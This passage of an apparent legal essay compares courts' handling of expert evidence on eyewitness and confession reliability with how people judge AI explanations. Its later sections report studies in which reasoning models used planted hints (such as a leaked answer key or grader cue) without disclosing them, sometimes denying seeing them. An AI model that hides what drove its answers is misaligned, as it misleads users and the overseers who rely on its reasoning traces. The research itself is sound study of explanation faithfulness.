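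Lady Justice Hallett went further in the Court of Appeal's *R v Anderson* (2012). The judges who accepted Conway's evidence in 2005 had not known of significant criticisms of his methods, and she doubted that their case would be decided the same way again. She also noticed that Conway's CV mentioned that case but not the later refusals, and suggested that he might amend it. *Proportionate Confiscation Orders and Hidden Assets*, published by the barristers' group Zenith Chambers, gives another reason for a refusal in 2006: Conway had given an opinion on the reliability of the complainants' evidence, which was for the jury to assess.

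If Conway's methods were unsound, he should not have testified at all, but if he went wrong by assessing the complainants, he could have testified only about childhood memory in general. His report in a Northern Irish appeal would have been easy to split this way. According to a judgment published by Judiciary NI, two sections formed a general guide to childhood memories and another commented on the specific complaints.

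The weakest objection is that jurors already know about early memory. People know that early memories are patchy, but few could say at what age a detailed memory becomes plausible. If researchers could establish that age, jurors would learn something from hearing it.

English judges deal with eyewitness evidence mainly by warning the jury themselves. The warning comes from *R v Turnbull*, a 1976 Court of Appeal decision that Hong Kong's courts also follow. According to CLIC's *Directions on identification evidence*, a guide to Hong Kong law, the judge must warn jurors of the special need for caution whenever the case depends wholly or substantially on a disputed identification. The judge should explain why, and add that an honest but mistaken witness can be convincing. If the identification is poor and nothing else supports it, the judge must stop the case. *Identification*, guidance from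 the Crown Prosecution Service, lists two further safeguards: a code for police identification procedures and a rule against "dock identification", in which a witness picks out the defendant in the courtroom.

A *Turnbull* warning could have helped Uriah Courtney's jurors, because both eyewitnesses were certain and wrong. But the jurors would not have learned from it how reliable a first choice made with 60% confidence is. The judge's power to stop a weak case may matter more, because it also protects defendants whose jurors would ignore a warning.

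### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

The Supreme Court of Canada set four conditions for expert evidence in *R v Mohan* (1994). A paediatrician accused of assaulting patients had wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he did not fit the profile of such an offender. The court held that expert evidence must be relevant, necessary, not barred by another rule, and given by a properly qualified expert. "Necessary" means more than helpful. Since 2015 judges must also weigh the benefits of admitting the evidence against the risks.

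Ontario's appeal court applied *Mohan* to expert evidence on eyewitnesses in *R v McIntosh and McCarthy* (1997). It held that a psychologist's testimony about the weaknesses of identification evidence would only remind jurors of their normal experience, and that the trial judge could caution them instead.

Canadian judges also trust themselves to assess memory when they sit without a jury. *Keeping Up Is Hard to Do* quotes an appeal decision about whether a complainant had remembered an event or confabulated it. The appeal judges said that trial judges routinely deal with intoxication and memory without experts. But this experience teaches trial judges less than it might seem to, because they seldom find out which witnesses were mistaken.

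According to the High Court of Australia in *Farrell v The Queen* (1998), Australian common law allows an expert to testify that a mental disorder impairs a witness's capacity to observe, recollect or express. Jurors rely on ordinary experience to decide whether the evidence is reliable. The judgment also discusses *Toohey*, a 1965 English case in which Lord Pearce compared such medical evidence to an eye test. If a witness claims to have seen something fifty yards away, an oculist may tell the jury that the witness cannot see beyond twenty yards.

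In much of Australia, legislation has replaced those limits. Section 79 of the Evidence Act 1995 admits an expert's opinion if it is based wholly or substantially on specialised knowledge gained through training, study or experience. The Act also abolishes the objection that a subject is common knowledge. Section 108C allows expert evidence about a witness's credibility, which under the Act includes the ability to observe and remember. The evidence must be an opinion that could substantially affect the fact-finder's assessment of that credibility, and the judge must give permission.

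Expert evidence does not replace the judge's own warning. Judges in New South Wales must tell jurors of the special need for caution about identifications and the reasons for it, according to *Identification evidence*, a guide for judges that the Judicial Commission of NSW last reviewed in April 2026.

In New Zealand, section 25 of the Evidence Act 2006 makes an expert's opinion admissible if the fact-finder is likely to obtain substantial help from it. A judge cannot exclude the opinion merely because it concerns a matter of common knowledge.

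A psychologist offering the same findings about eyewitnesses in Toronto and Wellington would therefore have a better chance of being allowed to testify in Wellington. Jurors in the two cities presumably know similarly little about memory, but judges differ in how helpful they require expert evidence to be. Experiments on memory can't settle how high that requirement should be.

### Children who say they were abused

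Most courts that let an expert testify still forbid vouching, which means giving an opinion on whether a particular witness should be believed. The ban is especially well developed in child abuse cases, where the expert usually testifies for the prosecution.

In *State v. Dudley* (2014), one of the child abuse cases behind *Kepner*, the Iowa Supreme Court allowed experts to explain behaviour that might make jurors doubt a child, such as appearing frightened on the witness stand or giving inconsistent accounts. The experts could not say that the child's symptoms were "consistent with" abuse, which the court regarded as indirect vouching.

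*State v. Leedom* (2020) shows what experts may still say. The expert, Colleen Brazil, described how abusers groom children and how children report abuse. She had never met the child, did not use her name, and did not connect her experience to the research. General testimony like this can help either side. In another case, the Iowa court said that *Dudley* would not stop an expert from testifying that child victims may conflate their memories of abuse.

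English judges enforce a similar ban. Rachael Pickett, a counsellor, saw a teenager for 12 to 18 months after the girl left her foster home in 2003. When the foster parents later stood trial for cruelty and sexual offences, the jury heard a written statement in which Pickett called the girl "damaged" and said she had a "deep belief in the truth of all that she ever shared with me". In *R v Jones & Anor* (2019), Lord Justice Coulson held in the Court of Appeal that the lawyers should have removed those remarks. Pickett could report what the girl had told her and how she had behaved, but not whether she believed her. The convictions stood because the girl and her sister gave strong evidence, and because the trial judge had made clear that the jury had to decide whether the sisters were telling the truth. The judge had also warned that a witness with "a swanky title" might be wrong.

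Pickett knew the girl far better than a research psychologist would have, but that did not give Pickett a tested method for telling a true account from a false one. Pickett's sincerity might have made jurors less likely to notice this.

Lord Justice Moses (2012), in *C v Regina*, stated the ban more broadly, ruling out expert evidence that "tends to convey" the expert's opinion about whether a complaint is true. Taken literally, this could exclude almost any expert on witnesses, since parties call such experts to make the jury believe somebody more or less. In practice judges draw finer distinctions. At one trial, which the Court of Appeal (2024) later described, a psychiatrist was allowed to tell the jury in general terms about some of the complainant's symptoms but not to give the diagnosis, complex post-traumatic stress disorder. The diagnosis would presumably have suggested to jurors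 that the trauma had happened.

### Confessions and lie detectors

Many people find it hard to imagine confessing to a serious crime they did not commit, so judges have more reason to think that jurors need help with a disputed confession. In *Regina v Blackburn* (2005), the English Court of Appeal considered a confession that a 15-year-old made after prolonged questioning. It accepted that people sometimes make "coerced compliant" confessions, in which they give in to pressure and admit something they know is false. Jurors could not be expected to know this from ordinary experience, so the trial court should have heard an expert. The *Turner* test can therefore favour admitting expert evidence when common sense is likely to mislead jurors.

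New York's highest court accepted in *People v. Bedessie* (2012) that experts on false confessions may testify in a suitable case. But it upheld the exclusion of Khemwatie Bedessie's expert, because his proposed testimony had too little to do with how the police had questioned her. In *People v. Powell* (2021) it upheld the exclusion of another such expert. Under *Bedessie*, the testimony must be relevant to the suspect and the interrogation, and the expert may not say whether the confession was reliable.

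The Privy Council, a court in London that still heard some appeals from New Zealand, took a similar position in *Pora v The Queen* (2015). Teina Pora had confessed to taking part in a rape and murder, but his accounts were contradictory and often implausible. Experts later diagnosed him with foetal alcohol spectrum disorder, which can make people more suggestible and more likely to invent things. The judges quashed his convictions, but they criticised the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson for stating that the confessions were unreliable. They said he should have explained how Pora's condition could have led to a false confession and left the conclusion to the court. They allowed exceptions where an expert could not substantially help the court without stating a conclusion.

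Gudjonsson's evidence would still have been useful without his conclusion. A lie-detector examiner's evidence usually would not, because the test result is an opinion about whether a particular person was lying. This may partly explain why courts have treated lie-detector evidence more harshly than expert evidence on memory ever since *Frye*.

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman accused of using methamphetamine had passed an Air Force lie-detector test and wanted to use the result as evidence at his court-martial. A military rule excluded all lie-detector results. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by eight votes to one, because scientists disagreed about how reliable the tests were. Four justices in the majority added that the rule protected the jury's role in judging credibility. The other four, in an opinion by Justice Kennedy, declined to adopt that reason.

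### *Zappey*: memory without an identification

In January 2026, the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether its hostility to eyewitness experts extended to experts on other kinds of memory. Stefan Zappey had taught German at an American school on a military base near Stuttgart. Four women testified that he had molested them in his classroom between 2006 and 2010, when they were six to nine years old. One had told an investigator that she forgot the experience until she saw a film about abuse in the Catholic Church. At the trial, she said that she had not forgotten it, but had understood what it was only when she saw the film. The jury convicted Zappey, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

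The women knew their teacher, so they could not have picked out the wrong man. The defence argued that their memories were unreliable, and called two psychologists.

The trial judge let Christopher Tillitski, who had practised for 30 years, explain how memories form and decay and how suggestion can alter them. The judge did not let him discuss whether a person's certainty shows that a memory is accurate, how interviews affect memory, or how people fill gaps in what they remember, and told him to call memories "inaccurate" rather than "tainted". The jury did not hear from Jeffrey Neuschatz, a professor who had studied memory for 20 years. He would have described experiments in which repeated questioning led some people to believe they had shaken hands with Bugs Bunny at Disney, where that character does not appear.

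Judge Abudu (2026), in *United States of America v. Stefan Eberhard Zappey*, upheld the convictions but refused to extend the bar on eyewitness experts to the whole science of memory. She reasoned that cross-examination lets jurors assess an identification but may not let them assess every other kind of memory, so trial judges should decide case by case whether an expert would help. Abudu called the question novel and expected it to arise more often. Many legislatures have extended or abolished the time limits for sexual abuse cases, so courts will hear more cases in which the main evidence is one person's memory of events from decades ago.

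The decision made it harder for eyewitness experts to testify. Abudu wrote that trial judges "must categorically exclude" expert testimony related to the credibility of eyewitnesses, and she relied on this rule to uphold the exclusion of Tillitski's evidence about identification studies. *Smith* had left open whether judges must always exclude such testimony, so *Zappey* supports Cone's claim that the circuit excludes these experts automatically.

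It is hard to find a psychological basis for treating the two kinds of expert differently. Picking out a stranger also relies on memory, and the weakness Barkett found in cross-examination is the same in both settings.

The change may not help defendants much either. Abudu found no error in the limits on Tillitski's testimony, although they excluded testimony on how certainty relates to accuracy, the point that mattered most in *Kepner*. She also agreed that Neuschatz would have repeated what Tillitski had said. The jury did hear Sharon Cooper, a paediatrician and prosecution witness who was not an expert on memory, say that survivors' memories of child sexual abuse do not fade. Tillitski was free to answer her on that point. Other evidence against Zappey included reports from two teachers and a dental assistant about his touching pupils.

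### Why experts may not vouch, and what jurors lose

Most of these courts let an expert explain what tends to make a kind of witness unreliable, but do not let the expert say whether the witness in the case is right. They usually justify this by saying that it is the jury's job to decide whom to believe.

That cannot be the whole justification. Experts routinely give opinions on other questions that juries must decide, such as whether a signature is forged, and jurors can reject those opinions. Australia and New Zealand have abolished the general rule against expert opinions on the very issue in dispute, and the American federal rules have largely done so. Kennedy made a similar objection in *Scheffer*.

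A better reason in *Dudley* is that an expert cannot accurately tell when a witness is being truthful. Nor can an expert accurately tell when an honest witness is mistaken. Suppose that 1,000 witnesses identify someone under the same conditions, and 800 of them are right. An expert who knows that figure can tell the jury about it, but cannot pick out the 200 who are wrong. If the expert vouches for one witness anyway, jurors may treat a guess as a scientific finding. Similarly, an auditor who knows only how often a model's explanations are faithful could not certify that a particular explanation is faithful, although no court has considered that comparison.

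This reason depends on the state of the science. The oculist in Lord Pearce's example comes close to saying that a particular witness is wrong, and nobody objects, because an eye test accurately measures that witness's sight. If psychologists could measure the accuracy of one person's memory equally well, the only remaining objection to their evidence would be the argument about the jury's role.

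A drawback of the ban is that jurors who hear only general testimony have to apply it themselves. This would have been fairly easy in *Kepner*, where jurors could have connected MacLin's point about repeated identifications with the video that both women had seen. It would have been harder in *Daniels*, where one victim made an immediate choice after a robbery at night. Jurors might learn that darkness hurts accuracy and that a quick choice is a good sign, but they would still not know how to combine the two.

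Courts have also made opposite demands of experts. The Iowa court approved of Brazil and MacLin partly because they did not connect their principles to the facts, while the New York court rejected Bedessie's expert because his testimony was not connected to them closely enough. Some of this difficulty would disappear if experts could say which of the conditions researchers have studied were present in the case, and how much difference each made in the studies. Schreiber Compo offered to do something like the first of these in *Daniels*, but Zappey's trial judge did not allow the experts to discuss the particular witnesses at all.

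Even with such help, jurors would have to decide whether the particular witness was mistaken. An expert would usually have no better way to decide this.

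## Deciding whether the people who judge need help

Expert testimony limited to how memory works in general helps only jurors who do not already know it. Judges have usually relied on their own impressions of what jurors know. *Seeing Is Believing* (Blair, 2018) recounts that the Kansas Supreme Court held in 1981 that eyewitness reliability fell "within the scope of the ordinary layman's knowledge and experience", and kept experts out for the next three decades. The court assumed jurors had knowledge that its own standard instruction lacked. Until 2012 the instruction told jurors to consider how certain the witness was, advice the court dropped because research had cast doubt on it. In 2014 the court also dropped its ban on experts, accepting that neither judges nor laypeople knew enough about how often eyewitnesses are wrong.

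### What people believe about memory

In *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, Simons and Chabris (2011) report an automated telephone survey of a representative sample of 1,838 Americans. Of these, 63% agreed that memory works like a video camera, 48% that a memory does not change once it has formed, and 37% that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict. Simons and Chabris put the same statements to 16 professors who had studied memory for more than ten years, and none agreed with any of the three. In the public survey, people with more education agreed less often, but about a quarter of those who had been to graduate school still thought one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict.

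An earlier survey, *Beyond the Ken?*, tested the courts' assumption on potential jurors in Washington, D.C. Simons and Chabris report that many of them also gave wrong answers about the nature of memory.

Other surveys are less discouraging. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, cites a 2006 survey of 111 laypeople and 64 experts, and a 2012 analysis that pooled 23 surveys of 4,669 laypeople. The table gives the percentages who agreed with three statements that most experts accept.

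| Statement | Laypeople, 2006 | Laypeople, 23 surveys | Experts, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness's memory reflects later information as well as what the witness saw | 60% | 72% | 94% |
| Witnesses sometimes pick out someone they saw in a different situation | 30% | 63% | 81% |
| Things other than accuracy can affect a witness's confidence | 50% | 73% | 95% |

On the pooled figures, about three members of a typical twelve-person jury would not accept that a witness's confidence can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The other nine might correct them in the jury room, but would have no evidence to show them. Surveys cannot settle whether a fact counts as common knowledge when nine jurors in twelve know it.

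Jurors also know more about some topics than others. Helm thinks people generally understand that poor light, distance and drink make a witness less reliable, but are more often wrong about what can alter a memory afterwards. The pooled analysis nevertheless found important gaps in what people know about conditions at the scene. Helm counts the effect of stress among the things people understand, but Blair says many people wrongly believe stress makes witnesses more accurate. A judge therefore has to consider each topic separately, as New York's highest court did in *LeGrand*. In *Daniels*, jurors hardly needed a psychologist to tell them that a hood makes a face harder to recognise, but they may have needed one to explain how incomplete police instructions affect a witness's choice.

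### Objections to the surveys

People may agree with a statement without meaning what a psychologist takes it to mean. Someone who says that memory works like a video camera may only mean that they can picture the past. Simons and Chabris reply that nearly all the experts read the statements the same way. This only partly answers the objection, because experts, unlike the public, recognise the dispute behind each statement. Simons and Chabris also worded every statement so that agreeing was the mistake, which would make anyone who tends to agree with recorded voices look ignorant. They chose topics on which they expected people to be wrong, and they warn against treating the results as a measure of the public's general knowledge of psychology.

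The format of the questions can also make people look better informed than they are. Houston, Hope and colleagues (2013) found that people agreed with experts more often when they chose from a list of answers than when they had to produce their own, as jurors must when they listen to a witness.

Kabzińska and Dukała (2026), in *Are legal professionals more knowledgeable about eyewitness testimony factors*, set 21 questions within descriptions of particular cases to address the criticism that earlier surveys were worded too abstractly. The 400 laypeople answered 60% correctly, so abstract wording probably does not explain all the errors in those surveys. The 313 judges and prosecutors did only slightly better, at 66%.

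Lay knowledge may also have improved since the early surveys, as the 2012 analysis concluded. A British survey, *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (2025), found that 45% of 419 members of the public agreed that the mind records events accurately, like a computer. This is lower than the 63% of Americans who agreed that memory works like a video camera, but the surveys used different wording in different countries, so comparing them can't show whether beliefs have changed. Even at 45%, most juries will include someone who holds this belief.

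Experts have also changed their minds about witness confidence. In *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 scientists and found that they now see value in a witness's initial confidence if the police ran the lineup properly. A survey that treats all trust in confidence as a mistake would therefore count some jurors' sensible answers as wrong.

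These objections do not justify the courts' habit of deciding by impression whether jurors need help, because judges do not know much about eyewitnesses either. Wise and Safer asked 160 American judges 14 questions, and the judges averaged 55%, according to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*. The judges were more likely than experts to think that jurors were knowledgeable, and long experience as a lawyer or judge had not improved their scores.

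*What Italian Defense Attorneys Know about Factors Affecting Eyewitness Accuracy* compares several groups that answered the same questions in separate surveys. American defence lawyers scored 79%, Italian defence lawyers 71%, Norwegian judges 66%, American judges 57%, Norwegians who had served on juries 53%, and American prosecutors 46%. Defence lawyers may do well because they have a professional reason to learn how eyewitnesses make mistakes. If American jurors know about as much as the Norwegian ones did, an American judge who rules that jurors don't need an expert knows little more than the jurors do.

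### From beliefs to verdicts

Jurors' beliefs about eyewitness research may not show how well they judge a witness, because they might judge well despite mistaken beliefs or fail to use what they know. Lee (2023), in *Juror Evaluation of Eyewitness Evidence*, varied whether the police gave the witness biased instructions for a lineup and whether the officer in charge knew which person was the suspect. The mock jurors knew about some good practices but not others, and neither factor affected their judgements about the case. In *Kepner*, MacLin wanted to explain both factors to the jury.

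Hicks (2017) reviewed the experiments for a dissertation and found that researchers disagree about whether jurors can tell accurate identifications from mistaken ones by listening to the witness. The viewers in Helm and Chen's experiment believed accurate statements more often than mistaken ones.

Jurors' reliance on a witness's confidence is a better reason to think they need help. In Cutler, Penrod and Stuve's study, confidence was the only clue that consistently swayed mock jurors. By the time of a real trial, a witness's confidence has had months or years to become misleading. Jurors who know that memory is fallible but have no other way to judge a particular memory will probably still rely on how sure the witness sounds.

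### Reading a model's explanation

People who read AI explanations may rely on similar clues. However, the experiments usually test whether readers can tell if a model's answer is right, rather than if its explanation is faithful, which is harder to score.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on the explanation. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, readers of ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct one about 59 or 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers were higher for the correct one 75 to 78 times in 100. The models therefore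 held information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations they scored 54 in 100, compared with 57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The models are several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

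In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested a model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and paid a bonus for every correct judgement. Each participant saw one of five kinds of display.

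| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace raised readers' acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, the same as with arguments on both sides. These results are more favorable to traces than the study's conclusion that traces persuade readers without informing them. That description fits the one-sided argument better, since it made readers accept more right and wrong answers. With only 25 people per display, the smaller differences could be chance. Readers accepted about half of the wrong answers with every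 display.

The same experiment provides some limited evidence of how people judge faithfulness. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answers, so the arguments could not record how the first model had reached those answers. Yet participants found them helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the traces the first model had written. An earlier study, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), found that false explanations reduced people's trust when they could compare several responses, but people who saw only one response, as most users do, tended to trust it whatever kind of explanation came with it.

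### Misreading the trace

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested more directly whether readers understand how a model uses its trace. They took traces that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 graduates the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it.

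In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model moved on to something else. A reader might reasonably choose the sentence that restated the problem instead, because it contained the number.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science or technology, familiarity with such traces, and time spent on a question made no measurable difference. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on those from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

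The test may exaggerate how badly people misread traces. Deleting a sentence has no effect if the model can find the same information elsewhere, and the length of each sprint was also in the original question. The model might have used the restatement when it was there and the question when it was not. Levy and colleagues also measured changes to one later sentence, and those changes need not affect the final answer. Their results are good evidence that readers cannot predict what a deletion will do, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the main steps of a calculation.

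Omissions are a more practical worry. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, along with a model's moral verdict and reasoning. The researchers had tampered with most of the reasoning. Readers reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it contained an invented detail, but in only 39% where it lacked a necessary step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound reasoning. Missing steps were the most common fault in the models' unaltered reasoning.

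Confident wording made readers less likely to notice errors, though it hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model. Readers who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the model more and find fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and finding an error may have caused some readers to reject the verdict.

A missing cause can be harder to notice than a missing step, because the argument may be complete without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an ordinary request for a timeline of an alternative history, in which the user called President Woodrow Wilson "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 attempts, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. Its knowledge of history had overridden the request, but nothing in the trace showed this.

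Readers do much better when they can check the answer. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, readers correctly judged whether answers were right 89–94% of the time, because the answers were easy to check. But a reader who can check an answer has little need for the explanation, and checking the answer does not show that the explanation is faithful.

### Which fact-finder is judging

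Jurors are nearly all laypeople, but the people who must decide whether to believe a model's explanation vary widely in their knowledge and powers. The experiments tested members of the public and, in one case, professional tutors. The conclusions below about developers, regulators and courts are inferences from what each can see and do.

Ordinary users are in the weakest position because they usually read one explanation and have no convenient way to test it. They also often see only a summary of the trace, which is how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present their models' reasoning, according to Palod and colleagues. The results of Steyvers and colleagues apply most directly to these users.

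A professional, such as a doctor on the hospital board in the earlier example, knows the subject but not the model. That knowledge gave only a little protection in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared how tutors and members of the public made tutoring decisions with an AI system's suggestions. When the system supported a wrong suggestion with highlighted passages and written reasoning, tutors made the wrong decision 72% of the time and the public 84%. With written reasoning alone, the figures were 75% and 80%, too close to show a real difference.

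A developer's safety team can usually read the whole trace and rerun the model with a changed question. Rerunning the model is probably more valuable, since familiarity with traces did not help participants in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. A safety team that only reads traces may therefore need more help than its members expect. However, only 12 of the 80 participants were unfamiliar with traces, and none had the experience of a full-time researcher.

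A regulator may employ people who know the research but depend on the developer for access to the model. Its staff could know that a model's explanations often omit the real cause and still be unable to find out whether a particular one does, so they need test results more than background on the general problem. A court is likely to need both. As in the eyewitness cases, the judge who decides whether an expert is necessary may not know what the expert would add.

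### A test for the fact-finder

A fact-finder can test whether it needs help by trying, before it reads an explanation, to name the conditions under which explanations of that kind fail. "AI makes mistakes" is too vague to count. The fact-finder should also be able to recognise those conditions in the case at hand and say how much they would lower its belief in the explanation. A juror in *Kepner* who gave less weight to the women's certainty because of the video would have passed this test.

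Suppose the hospital board's AI system ranks a patient first and gives her blood pressure as the reason. A board that passes the test would say that something else, such as her postcode, might also have affected the ranking, and would propose changing the postcode and running the system again. A board that would only ask whether the explanation made medical sense needs help, because it would be judging the explanation's plausibility.

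People can be wrong about whether they would pass. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, how well participants expected to do had no clear relation to how well they did. An organisation that relies on such explanations could instead test its staff with a method from *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), in which researchers insert errors into some displays of a model's reasoning and leave others intact. Staff who believe the flawed explanations as often as the sound ones need help.

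## Finding out how accurately models explain themselves

A fact-finder who fails that test needs help from someone who knows how accurate models' explanations are. A judge applying *Daubert* would ask whether anyone has tested an expert's methods and how often they go wrong, and a fact-finder could reasonably ask an auditor the same. Eyewitness researchers can measure error rates because they stage the theft and know who the thief was. Researchers who study models have no record of why a model gave an answer, so they plant a cause and see whether the model reports it, or check whether the explanation fits how the model behaves in other cases.

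Experiments justify warning a fact-finder about some specific weaknesses in AI explanations. For example, models rarely admit that they followed one of their own earlier answers. No experiment has produced an error rate that holds for AI explanations in general, and some published rates depend heavily on how the researchers scored the explanations.

### Planting a hint

To test a model's explanation, a researcher adds something to a question that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the addition. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, using traps like the run of As in the quiz about Australia's capital. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls their work the foundational demonstration that something in a prompt can influence a modern language model without appearing in its explanation.

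In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not assume that a long trace was complete. When Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints more often, the models disclosed this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that in some cases a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but used the hint anyway.

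Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that option. In another, the answer supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. For each case, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the trace and judged whether it showed that the answer depended on the hint.

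By that measure, the models disclosed the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two models with 32 billion parameters disclosed it 56.3% and 81.0% of the time, so size did not explain the difference.

Young also marked the traces by searching for keywords, then asking a panel of three models about any trace in which the search found nothing. The table compares the disclosure rates for the five text hints.

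| Hint | Marked by Claude Sonnet 4 | Marked by keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

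The two methods differ most on the professor. A keyword search counts any trace that mentions the professor's view, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the model relied on it. If a model noted the professor's view, worked through the problem and arrived at the professor's option, the search would count the trace but Sonnet might not. The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 when Young used keywords and seventh when Sonnet did the marking.

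DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the marking was more generous, and the company serving the model may have updated it in the meantime. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed to the gap. A fact-finder who heard only one of the figures would form quite a different view of the model from one who heard only the other.

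Another of Young's comparisons matters more to ordinary users. The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but in only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong a word, because a short final answer leaves out most of the trace. The counts are also only approximate because they rely on keywords. Still, a user who reads only the answer will usually not find out about the hint.

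Experiments with hints can also mislead researchers. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options, and models may treat helpful hints differently. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young also ran each question only once with each hint. A model whose answers sometimes vary between runs will occasionally pick the hinted option by chance, and its trace will then look dishonest for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

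A deeper objection is that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these failed traces with three dots. If the answer changed again, the trace had contributed to it. In many settings more than 20% of the failed traces had contributed to the answer, and in one setting 60% had. In another test, they made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. For one model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that mattered.

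Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try again. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. They take this to mean that the model's single traces were incomplete rather than false. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would still mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 89% of the time, and most users read one trace. When the hint was an answer key in tags or a pattern of black squares, further attempts made almost no difference.

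Zaman and Srivastava are right that when a hint is missing from a trace, that does not prove the rest of the trace irrelevant. Whether this helps the fact-finder depends on what was missing. If the hospital board's system used both blood pressure and the patient's postcode, an explanation that mentions only blood pressure is incomplete, and the board would most want to know about the postcode.

### Predicting the model's other answers

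Planted hints are also becoming less useful because they influence newer models less often, and researchers can study disclosure only when a hint works. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured the information explanations provide rather than what they omit. They reason that an accurate explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

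Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer who believes this should expect a different prediction for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same. Mayne and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in no more than two respects, and most came from real records, which helped avoid implausible cases. Five models acted as observers. Each saw one case and the tested model's answer to it, then predicted the tested model's answer to the other case, once without the explanation and once with it.

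The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. A score of 100% would mean that observers were always right with the explanation, and a negative score would mean that the explanation made them less accurate.

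All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that observers would otherwise have got wrong. Observers' accuracy rose by only about 4 to 11 percentage points, because they were already fairly accurate without any explanation. Using reasoning traces instead of explanations written for the user led to the same conclusion.

Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations that led all five observers to the wrong prediction. These made up 15% of the smallest model's explanations and 6–9% of the leading models'. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.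 Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Nobody could have detected the inconsistency from GPT-5.2's first explanation, because the principle was respectable and the model applied it correctly.

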